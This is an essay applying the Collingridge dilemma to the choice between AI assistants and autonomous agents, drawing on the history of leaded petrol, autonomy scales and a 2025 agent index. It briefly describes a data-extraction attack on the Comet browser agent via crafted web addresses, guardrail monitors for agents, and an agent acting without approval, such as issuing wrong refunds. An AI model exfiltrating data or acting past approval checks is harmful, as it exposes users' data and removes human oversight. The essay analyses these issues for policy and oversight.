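# The Collingridge Dilemma and the Choice Between AI Assistants and Autonomous Agents

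## The dilemma of control, and the choice it is applied to

David Collingridge, a researcher in the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, described the dilemma of control, often called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about the harm it may do to justify the change. By the time they can see the harm, "control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling's 2018 review of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The dilemma seems to apply to the choice that developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) now face between systems that mainly help a person who decides each step and systems that pursue goals on their own.

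The claim joins two separate conditions. The first concerns knowledge. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, effective control requires people to know what the risks are, which activities influence them, and by what causal mechanism. People seldom know all this about a young technology, because its design is still changing and many of its effects appear only after people have deployed it at scale and adjusted their behaviour to it. At worst, nobody can list the possible outcomes. This is ignorance in the strict sense, whereas risk means that people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them.

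The other condition is power. Changing a technology takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, and support gets scarcer as firms and users build their plans around it. Collingridge called the end state entrenchment, which Genus and Stirling trace to his 1979 article *The Entrenchment of Technology* and to the third chapter of the book. A technology is entrenched when other technologies, habits and investments have adjusted to it, so that changing it means changing them too. More information does not help much at that point, because a government may know exactly what is wrong and still be unwilling to pay for the change.

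### Lead in petrol

Collingridge knew the case of lead in petrol closely. He supervised McEvoy's doctoral research on it, reported in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979). The longer history comes from Needleman and Gee's chapter *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, in a European Environment Agency volume. Needleman was a party to the later dispute, so the chapter's judgements of motive deserve more caution than its dates.

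Engine knock is the metallic ringing made when part of the fuel detonates ahead of the flame. It wastes power and can ruin a piston. It also gets worse as compression rises, and manufacturers hoped to use high compression to get more work out of each gallon. Researchers at General Motors first tried lead as a cure in 1921, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, when other additives were already familiar. In October of that year Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel to a meeting of engineers, as Bill Kovarik recounts in a panel within Needleman and Gee's chapter. But alcohol from farm waste would have cost two dollars a gallon. A small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped the knock cheaply, and it went on sale in 1923.

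In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, had already warned the US Public Health Service that lead oxide dust would probably linger in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors about the risk. Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, had no experimental data, and expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. In October 1924 five workers from a Standard Oil plant that made the additive died within about a week, and another 35 showed severe neurological symptoms. New York State then banned sales.

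In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on leaded petrol. Industry speakers pointed to its undisputed benefits and to the lack of evidence that it endangered the public, as opposed to factory workers. Yandell Henderson, professor of physiology at Yale, predicted that poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government recognized the danger. His forecast outlined Collingridge's dilemma fifty-five years before Collingridge did, though Henderson thought he already knew what the harm would be.

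The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had set up to make the additive, suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers over seven months, and reported in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer exposure and wider use might give a different result, and urged the Public Health Service to keep investigating, but the Service never did. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and General Motors ran and paid for every study of the additive for the next forty years. The ignorance of those decades therefore came partly from a real gap in knowledge and partly from a failure to look.

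Meanwhile, engines and refineries adjusted to lead. According to Kovarik, at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained the additive by the mid-1930s. McEvoy describes a positive feedback loop in which better fuel allowed designers to raise compression ratios, and the new engines then needed better fuel. By his figures, raising the ratio from 7:1 to 9.5:1 improved thermal efficiency by 10 per cent and required about ten more points on the octane scale, which measures resistance to knock. By the late 1970s European engines ran at 9:1 to 11:1 and needed 99-octane petrol. Refineries normally produced premium petrol at 93 to 95 octane and added lead to reach 99. Reaching 99 without lead would have taken more crude oil and energy, and some refineries lacked the equipment. Lead also protected the valve seats of cars already on the road. A ban in 1925 would have affected a product only two years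 old, but fifty years later it meant changing cars, refineries and oil consumption together.

Expert opinion also settled around the additive. Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who had spoken first for industry in 1925, ran a laboratory endowed by Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. He found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in farmers outside Mexico City, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and, at such levels, harmless. In his view, lead became harmful above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge, in his discussion of expertise, called the domination of a research field by a few authorities the "Kehoe" problem.

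The challenge came in 1965 from Clair Patterson, a geochemist outside the field who was known for dating the Earth. He argued that a common level of lead was not necessarily a natural one. He and his colleagues estimated that modern people had about 600 times as much lead in their bodies as pre-industrial people. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

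Regulators eventually controlled lead in petrol for two reasons. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet the new Clean Air Act, and lead ruins the platinum in them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed rules in February 1972 and later, as McEvoy records, split them in two. One required lead-free petrol to be on general sale by July 1974, purely to protect the converters. The other cut the lead in petrol generally, to protect health. The EPA issued the final health rule on 6 December 1973, and Ethyl challenged it in court the same day. The manufacturers won at first, but lost on appeal in 1976 and again at the Supreme Court. Between 1976 and 1980 the use of lead in petrol halved, and the lead in the average American's blood fell by 37 per cent.

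The best-known evidence that everyday exposures harm children came after the rule. Needleman's study, published in 1979, measured lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and linked higher lead to lower IQ. Needleman later put the difference at five points, while Sutton, in *Chemistry World*, put it at four. In 1979 McEvoy still judged most of the evidence on environmental lead barely circumstantial, and he expected that any decision to act would have to be made in "gross ignorance".

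American regulators therefore acted before the science was settled, but half a century after the first warning. Senate hearings in 1966 and new public money for research had weakened the industry's control over the subject. But much of the change came about because the largest carmaker involved now had its own reason to want lead gone. The case is therefore stronger evidence for the dilemma's claim about power than for its claim about knowledge, since several experts had identified the danger in time. It leaves room for the objection that knowledge does not always come late.

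Collingridge presented the dilemma near the front of his book as the problem to solve, not as his conclusion. He believed, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that people inevitably make mistakes, and he put little hope in better forecasts. He wanted decisions that people could still correct once they turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justice, that later writers have cited the dilemma far more often than they have engaged with the rest of his argument.

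### Assistants, agents and steering

Lead was one of two workable answers to the same problem, and the choice between them mattered more than it seemed to at the time. AI presents a similar choice. For example, suppose an ordinary software fault sometimes makes an online shop charge a customer twice.

A programmer might paste an error report and the payment code into a chat window and ask what is wrong. The system answers that the code sends a second charge whenever the bank is slow to reply, and proposes a few new lines. The programmer reads them, perhaps rewrites one, runs the tests and puts the change live. Used this way, the system is an assistant because it only answers or proposes, while a person decides on and carries out each consequential step.

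Or the programmer might give the system access to the code, the tests and the release tools, and type a single instruction to stop the double charges. The system searches the files, reproduces the fault, edits the code, runs the tests, finds that one fails, tries again and releases the fix. It may then look up the affected customers and refund them. The programmer sees the result. This system is an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, without approval of each one, using tools that change things outside it.

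The same model can serve in both arrangements, but the point at which a person can catch a mistake differs. If the diagnosis is wrong, the first programmer has a bad suggestion on the screen, while the second may have several hundred wrong refunds. The second has also saved an afternoon, which is why people want agents. Many products fall between the two.

Steering means any deliberate attempt to change which of these designs get built and used. Governments can steer through law, developers by deciding whether a product must ask before it acts, funders by choosing which research to pay for, and customers by refusing to buy a system that releases code without a human signature. The history of leaded gasoline has examples of most of these. The Public Health Service passed up a chance to steer in 1926, and the EPA took one in 1973. General Motors arguably did as much as the EPA by changing what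 its cars could burn. Ethyl steered in the opposite direction by refusing, according to Kovarik, to let dealers wholesale its additive if they used alcohol in their other fuels. When a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took up alcohol fuel in 1974, he did not know that anyone had worked on it before him.

A government with no policy on agents therefore leaves others to steer their development. Genus and Stirling argue that European innovation policy treats innovation as good in general, regardless of its kind or the alternatives it may foreclose. They also warn that efforts at "responsible innovation" can put more work into carrying out the established path than into choosing one. For AI, one path is assistants-first, which would put effort and deployment into assistants while holding agents back. Another is agents-first, which would favour agents as soon as they work.

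The comparison with lead has limits. Lead was a single substance, and chemists could measure it in air, blood and teeth. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts a technology among the hardest cases if it is a diffuse, loosely defined capability, or if its harm depends heavily on how people respond to it. Both descriptions seem to fit AI assistants and agents fairly well. Their effects may be harder to establish than those of lead, and there may be no equivalent of a blood test to settle disputes. However, software is quicker to change than a refinery, at least until other things depend on it.

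For the choice between assistants and agents, the dilemma comes down to three questions. How much do people now know about the effects of each design? How much of the present course could they still change, and how difficult would that be? Does what they know justify making that change now, while it may still be easy?

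## What separates an assistant from an agent

The programmer sets the goal in both ways of fixing the shop's double charges. But the agent acts without approval of each step, has tools that reach the live shop and its payments, and may work for an hour, while the assistant in the chat window answers in seconds. Some of the agent's actions are also harder to undo than others. A programmer can usually withdraw a bad release within minutes, but refunds sent to the wrong people may never be recovered.

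The difference has at least five dimensions: who sets the goal, who approves the steps, which tools the system has, how long it runs, and whether people can undo what it does. These can vary independently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate two of them by distinguishing agency from autonomy. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, so a system with few tools has less of it. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user's involvement. A program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while a system with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

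### Five levels of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice of grading automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, which defines each level by the role left to the user.

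Feng and colleagues sketch how a system would behave at each level of autonomy, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same, to show that developers can choose the level. In their example, the user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The system suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code. |
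| 2 | Collaborator | The system drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. |
| 3 | Consultant | The system plans and does the work, asking the user which literature to explore. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The system turns to the user only when it is blocked, for instance by a login page, or needs a signature for a consequential action. |
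| 5 | Observer | The system produces the whole report. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

An assistant is a system at level 1, where the person decides and carries out every step that matters. Systems at levels 3 to 5 are agents, provided their tools can change something. Level 2 is debatable because the system carries out some tasks itself, but the person can see the work and take over at any time.

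These are sketches, not experiments, and they mostly track how involved the user is, not whether anyone can undo an action. A level 4 system that drafts internal memos may therefore be less worrying than a level 2 system that moves money.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels is also hard to reconcile with their own argument that a capable system can still ask before every action. An evaluator would first run the system alone on a set of tasks, then add human help round by round until it passed. A system that passed alone would count as level 5. The test therefore measures how much help a system needs, which depends largely on its capability.

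### Thirty products at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 products publicly available on 31 December 2025. It started from 95 candidates and kept those that reached at least level 2, could make three or more tool calls unaided, had write access to a computer, and had either a large public following or a significant company behind them. The Index therefore describes prominent agents and cannot show how common agents are compared with assistants. It relied on public documents and demonstrations, without testing how the products behaved, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

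Twelve of the products are chat applications with added tools. The ordinary chat modes of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message, which puts them between levels 1 and 3. The five browser agents, which click and type on websites, operate at levels 4 and 5. Two of them, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give the user no easy way to intervene until the task is finished.

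The other 13 are platforms that businesses use to build their own agents, and their level changes between design and deployment. While an employee designs a workflow, the platform's AI helps at level 1 or 2. Once the employee deploys the agent, it often runs at levels 3 to 5 and starts by itself when an email arrives or a database record changes. The person who set its goal may not be present when it acts.

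Approval rules vary as much. Three agents that work in a programmer's command line ask before they edit files or run commands, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk points such as logins and payments. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four have no documented way even though their agents run on their own, and on some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent at once. An undocumented stop control may still exist, but a customer choosing between products would have little other evidence.

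### Where people make the choice

Developers and customers settle these matters at four layers: the model's training, the harness (the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop), the default permissions, and the customer's settings.

Training affects whether a model tends to pursue goals at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually add goal-directedness afterwards, by training the model to follow instructions and rewarding outputs that people prefer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven, whether or not developers want that. If that is right, a company cannot simply choose to build a model that is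 both docile and very capable.

The same model can be an assistant or an agent, depending on its harness (the software around it). Holden Karnofsky, quoted by the pseudonymous writer Gwern in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, described the difference using two lines of instructions. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some result. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent executes the action. In most software, a programmer can change the second line without changing the first. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write a multi-step agent as a two-line loop that runs the next step as long as the model's output indicates that it should continue.

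The same company's models can power either an assistant or an agent. OpenAI's models answer questions in ChatGPT and then wait. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the business platforms in the Index, also runs only on OpenAI models, but Staufer and colleagues place its deployed agents at level 5 when events trigger them.

Breeze also illustrates the remaining two layers. By default it requires approval for an agent's actions, but the customer can turn this off, and agents that start automatically can run without approval. Other platforms for building agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, offer optional guardrails and mostly leave customers to set them up. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot foresee every use, while the customer cannot inspect the model. Neither is well placed to judge the finished agent. By their main count, only four of the 30 products had a published safety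 report on the agent itself rather than on the model inside it.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and surroundings, so adding a tool for editing a database could invalidate it. This seems right, since the level depends on the whole combination and a certificate for the model alone would mean very little.

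### Hard cases

A coding tool that asks before running each command falls between the two definitions, because the person decides each step but the system carries it out. If the programmer switches on automatic approval, the model stays the same, but the tool becomes an agent because a person no longer decides each step.

A programmer who leaves the approval requests on but clicks "yes" two hundred times without reading is harder to classify. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping and list it as an open problem for level 4. They also observe that if a simple approval is all that separates a level 4 agent from a risky result, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent. An unread click should probably count as no approval. But because the requests are still on, the developer can improve them, for example by having the agent ask less often and only about steps that nobody can undo.

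A research tool that only reads is the opposite case. It may work for half an hour and choose its own sources without consulting anyone. Staufer and colleagues rate "deep research" modes at levels 3 to 5, although their own criteria for inclusion require write access. If an agent is something whose tools change things outside it, a read-only research tool is an assistant that takes a long time to answer, and its mistakes affect the outside world only if someone believes its report.

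That holds only if reading is all it does. Fetching a web page means sending a request, and a request can carry information out. In 2025, security researchers showed that specially built web addresses could make Comet extract data from services connected to it. A research tool with access to both a company's files and the open web can therefore leak the files, even without permission to write anything.

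A chat system that persuades a person to act is formally an assistant, because it has no tools and the person carries out every step. Karnofsky thought such systems would have no reason to deceive. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Gwern replies that the point of directions is that people follow them. If enough drivers take the same recommended shortcut, they will change the traffic, and may make it worse for everybody, even though the program drives none of the cars.

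The distinction depends on what the training rewards. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a forum discussion, includes the suggestion that a tool searches for an answer separately from choosing how to present it. When a developer trains a system on whether its answers are correct, its influence on people is a side effect. But if the developer trains it on what people do after reading the answers, the system earns its reward by influencing them, which makes it closer to an agent even if people only use it through a chat window. Many current systems fall in between, because their developers reward answers that users approve of.

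### Why tools may turn into agents

Gwern argues in a 2016 essay, since revised, that a preference for tools cannot last. Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law. If a person's review takes a share *h* of the total time, making everything else faster can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a person who accounts for half of the delay in a trading system limits it to twice its present speed.

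The pressure to remove the programmer's review grows as the AI improves. Suppose a repair takes 100 minutes, 10 of which are the review. Removing the review would save a tenth of the time. If the AI then gets ten times faster at its own 90 minutes of work, the total falls to 19 minutes, and removing the same 10-minute review would save more than half of it.

Gwern adds that the person's contribution may shrink too. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, a growing share of wins came from the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. People now mainly prepare the openings. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, and human judgement may not become unnecessary as quickly in deciding which customers deserve a refund.

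The other part of the case is about intelligence. Gwern's essay offers what it calls a trivial proof that the best agent should at least equal the best tool, assuming the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. An agent can always choose to only communicate, in which case it performs exactly like a tool, and it can do better wherever action helps. This argument compares the best performance each could reach and leaves out the harm done while the agent is learning. It also assumes the agent will learn when to hold back, and people worry about exactly that assumption.

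Much of the supporting evidence also concerns a different kind of action. Gwern counts it as an action when a neural network picks which part of an image to process, or when an automated search picks a better network design. The essay's best example is AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. But it played only inside the game, and the finished program could have advised a human player. The argument gives developers good reason to let systems act and experiment during training, but much less guidance on what permissions the finished product needs.

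A shorter forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. A person could still reject that plan, and whether people would is largely Gwern's economic question.

The economic argument is the stronger of the two. It explains why companies want agents, but it does not show that they will adopt them for every use. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, "but the pressure will always be there".

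### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues accept that the pressure exists and propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which has two parts. A world model generates causal theories to explain the available observations. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer Y is true given a question X. If asked whether a patch to the payment code will cause wrong refunds, it might return 0.03.

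The design follows from their account of agency, which has three parts: intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness. They want to keep the intelligence, greatly reduce the affordances and remove the goals. The training objective has one correct probability for each question, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for the effect it might have. They admit that real training only approximates this ideal, but they expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it.

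They foresee three uses for it: helping scientists, helping to build more advanced AI safely, and acting as a guardrail on agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. *AI Safety* (2026) describes it supervising an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch.

LawZero, the non-profit Bengio launched to develop the idea, has since produced a formal argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that learns from statements labelled to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. LawZero states in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers,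 and that training is extremely unlikely to produce a system capable of this by accident under the stated conditions.

This is a mathematical argument about a system that LawZero is still building. Bengio told the press at the launch that the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). He also said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. So the plan depends on someone spending as much on the predictor as others spend on agents.

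Even a perfect predictor would not settle the choice between assistants and agents. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal, and have other software carry out the answers. The 2026 paper also states that its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agent. The software around a model can therefore make it part of an agent, even if developers carefully trained the model not to be one.

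The Scientist AI is an assistant when it advises scientists, and the economic pressure applies to it in full. Using it as a guardrail is a better answer to Gwern's argument, because an automated check could keep up with an agent when a human reviewer could not. But the result is a supervised agent. Someone still has to set the risk limit above which the guardrail blocks an action, and a customer who wants fast results might set it rather high.

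Favouring tools could also backfire. *llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that language models that plan well might make later agents more dangerous, and that it might be better to speed up agents and slow down these models. That conclusion follows only if nobody can hold agents back for long, which is the point in dispute.

### The case against full autonomy

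Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face oppose only fully autonomous agents and prefer systems that leave people some control. They collected claims about agents from surveys, products and news reports, sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each value would fare as autonomy increases. For some values they found both benefits and drawbacks. More autonomy can make a system more helpful and efficient, for example. Privacy, safety and security only got worse in their assessment. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

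To show the value of human control, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error. The example is a good argument for keeping a person in charge of irreversible decisions, but it is less relevant to decisions like whether to issue a refund.

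Their analysis rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and their position depends heavily on where full autonomy begins. Their scale ranks systems by how much the model controls the flow of the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on the flow. At successive levels above that, the model picks between paths, chooses tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it creates and executes new code. By that description, an ordinary coding agent is fully autonomous even if a programmer approves every command. Elsewhere they define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment.

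Other writers define full autonomy differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues had already found level 5 products on sale. Depending on the definition, a law against "full autonomy" could therefore ban nothing or a good part of the software industry's current tools. The narrower definition is more useful because it depends on whether somebody has set limits that the system cannot rewrite. Feng and colleagues would allow level 5 in some such cases, including closed environments where the agent's actions have no outside consequences.

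Mitchell and colleagues argue about what people should build, while Gwern predicts what they will build, so both could be right.

### Which layers offer a real choice

Very few companies can choose between assistants and agents through training. Nearly all the products in the Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a decision by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could affect most of the market. But that decision would be slow and expensive to reverse, and it could make agents safer or less capable without ensuring that people use the models as assistants.

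Developers have the most freedom over the harness and the default permissions. Without retraining the model, they can require a product to get approval before it issues refunds. But each developer decides only for its own product, and a rival can put the same model in a harness that doesn't require approval. Seven of the 30 products have harnesses or frameworks that anyone can copy, and 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools.

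Customers can choose too, but a setting that one manager turns on is easy for the next to turn off. It is better to put the check outside the AI product. If a shop's payment system requires a named person to approve refunds above a certain sum, that rule still applies when the shop switches to another model or harness.

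## Whether knowledge always comes after control is lost

A shop can decide, before any AI agent has sent a wrong refund, that a named person must approve large ones. The owner needs to know very little about AI to justify this rule, because people and ordinary software have been sending money to the wrong accounts for years. The dilemma of control is therefore not a law. If it were, nobody could ever know enough to justify an early precaution like this.

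Collingridge did not go quite that far. He called controlling a technology "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which leaves room for exceptions. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, noticed that Collingridge never set the dilemma out as a formal argument, and supplied one:

- Either a technology is at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or it is at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow.
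- At the early stage, control is not possible.
- At the late stage, control is not feasible.
- Therefore control is either impossible or infeasible.

The argument is valid, so rejecting its conclusion means rejecting a premise, and Croy rejects the first. He thinks many technologies, perhaps most, lie between the two stages, where people can predict some effects with some reliability. In 1908 nobody could foresee what the car would do to the air. The electric car of 1990 was arguably a new technology too, but people could forecast its consequences far more accurately. Croy also complains that Collingridge gives no guidance on which technologies count as new.

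Let *K* be the date by which people know enough about a harm to justify a particular change, and *C* the date after which they would find that change too burdensome to make. The dilemma holds if *K* falls after *C*, but if *K* falls first, people can act in the time between them. The definitions allow either order, and the order depends partly on the change. A minor precaution needs less evidence than a ban, so its *K* comes earlier. People may also disagree about *K* itself. For leaded petrol, Henderson would have put it no later than 1925, while the committee of 1926 thought it had not arrived.

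### Assumptions about time, knowledge and power

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and doubt all three. They write about technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects as a basis for political decisions.

The dilemma assumes that a technology moves from an early stage to a late one. Liebert and Schmidt connect this assumption with a linear model of innovation, in which a technology passes from science to the market and is easier to control at the science end. The model leaves out feedback loops and the people and institutions that might redirect a project. Liebert and Schmidt prefer to think of innovation as a network, and they note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

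Software looks more like a network. A company may sell a coding agent to thousands of programmers while it is still finding out whether the same model can handle refunds. The technology is then at a late stage in one use and an early stage in another, and experience with coding may help with refunds. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) proposed a way to gather such knowledge sooner, by combining social and policy research with scientific and engineering work from the start and including studies of similar past cases.

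But feedback does not always help. Feedback between fuel and engine design, for example, further entrenched leaded fuel. If technologies don't develop linearly, there is no single moment when early becomes late, but other things can still come to depend on a technology until nobody wants to pay to change it.

The dilemma rests on the assumption that only a reliable forecast counts as knowledge. Collingridge wrote that nobody could foresee a technology's development "in any detail", because it depended on "a whole bundle of unknown factors". Liebert and Schmidt object that people can also know what developers intend. They describe modern research as technoscience, in which seeking understanding has merged with making useful things, so researchers have practical purposes from the start. Outsiders can question those purposes without forecasting anything. Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the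 future*, adds that many new technologies build on older ones or combine them. People therefore know a good deal about the risks at the beginning, or could if they looked.

Developers of agents openly aim to get work done without a person approving each step. That aim alone shows that people will catch some mistakes later, or never. But knowing a technology's purpose is little help in predicting its side effects. Midgley wanted to stop engine knock, and lead did that very well. Schmidt's main example, synthetic biology, also suggests a limit to early knowledge. He thinks the field aims to harness self-organisation for technical ends. If it succeeds, he expects highly autonomous systems whose risks would be hard to assess. Autonomy also separates agents from assistants, so by his reasoning early knowledge should be harder to get for agents.

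In the dilemma, power belongs to a controller, such as a legislature, that acts on a technology from outside. Liebert and Schmidt compare this to an engineer observing a machine tool, predicting its behaviour and adjusting it. They note that Collingridge sometimes uses the passive voice, which hides who would do the controlling. They think researchers and others inside the process can also shape the technology, without waiting for a central authority.

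Insiders often have more power than legislators to change a technology, but also more reason to leave it alone. General Motors was an insider when it fitted catalytic converters, which helped to get rid of lead. The developer of an AI agent can likewise change a default permission without waiting for a law. But Ethyl was also an insider, and it had reason to keep lead in use.

In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann (2010) doubts that anyone can shape the future. He argues that people can act only in the present, where they create the conditions for what comes next without determining it. He therefore thinks it strange to look for the right moment to intervene, because that would require knowing remote outcomes in advance. Societies can instead try something, observe the result and adjust. Nordmann acknowledges that Collingridge wanted ongoing control of roughly this kind and did not expect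 to control the future through knowledge. The objection applies more to people who use the dilemma to call for better forecasts than to Collingridge.

His advice suits the shop, which can decide about refund approvals this week and reverse the decision next month. It is less helpful when the result takes twenty years to appear, as with children's exposure to lead. Liebert and Schmidt hope to deal with the dilemma but do not believe that anyone can eliminate it completely. They warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria for controllable technology seriously, they might stop developing new technologies at all.

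### Society inside the technology

A related charge is that Collingridge treated society as outside technology. Genus and Stirling attribute this "externalist" reading to Johnston (1984) and Kiran (2012). Collingridge answered in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well", a reply Genus and Stirling call somewhat defensive.

In *Responsible design* (2011), Kiran argues that technology and society help to define each other, and he rejects any framework that defines them independently. He develops the point in *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?* (2012), using a Dutch project on telecare, which lets doctors and nurses look after patients at home from a distance. He argues that designers who try to settle every ethical question through technical requirements ignore how patients and staff will shape the technology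 by using it, and that designers should leave room for this.

*Beyond checklists* (Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, 2015) reports that some physicians refused telecare equipment even though they had no objection to how it worked. They refused because it required them to hand part of their responsibility to a telecare centre, and they did not want to become that kind of doctor. Telecare nurses could not see their patients and so could not judge them by their looks, which made discrimination less likely. An engineer studying the device alone would probably have missed both effects.

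Kiran and colleagues separate "hard" impacts, such as pollution, unemployment and injury, whose risk people can quantify, from "soft" impacts, which are changes in roles, relationships and norms. Soft impacts are harder to predict, and there is no established method for predicting them. They may also change the standards by which people judge the technology. For example, the contraceptive pill separated sex from procreation and so contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. Anyone assessing the pill beforehand by the morals of the day would have used standards that the pill later helped change.

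The charge seems unfair to Collingridge, because his idea of entrenchment is about how society adjusts to a technology. It has more force against his account of the early stage, where he writes as if the effects already existed and people could not see them yet. If users help to decide what a technology becomes, some of the missing knowledge does not exist before they use it. For example, a developer can test whether a coding tool asks before it runs a command, but programmers determine whether they will still read the request after the two-hundredth time.

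The criticism implies that early knowledge is harder to get than Collingridge supposed, at least for soft impacts. But it also implies that control is less hopeless, because users who shape a technology can reshape it, as the physicians did by refusing.

### Risks that people have managed well

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tests the dilemma against history. He treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, each of which can be strong or weak in a given case. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, pollution and cars in the 1960s and 1970s. Parson looks at the decades since and finds many successes in controlling technological risks. He groups these into three types and contrasts them with three types of difficult case, but admits that the types overlap and leave some cases out.

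Most of the successes involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. Chemists understand what comes out of an exhaust pipe even when the engine is new because, as Parson puts it, innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table". Regulators could identify the harm early, although they were usually slow to act on it. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before people began to clean them up. Those who want controls often lose at first, but their case becomes easier to make as the number of cars grows and engineers show that cleaner ones are affordable. Parson counts this as success only where the environment can withstand the delay.

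Nuclear power is a harder test. Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology. Serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so people can learn little about them in advance from calculation or experience. But control was unusually strong. Engineers could build in several independent layers of safety, and competent organisations ran a fairly small number of plants. The possible disaster was also so frightening that hardly anyone opposed strict control in general, and disagreements were over details. Parson calls this embedded precaution, meaning caution built into equipment and routines without knowing exactly which failures to expect. He also finds it in civil aviation.

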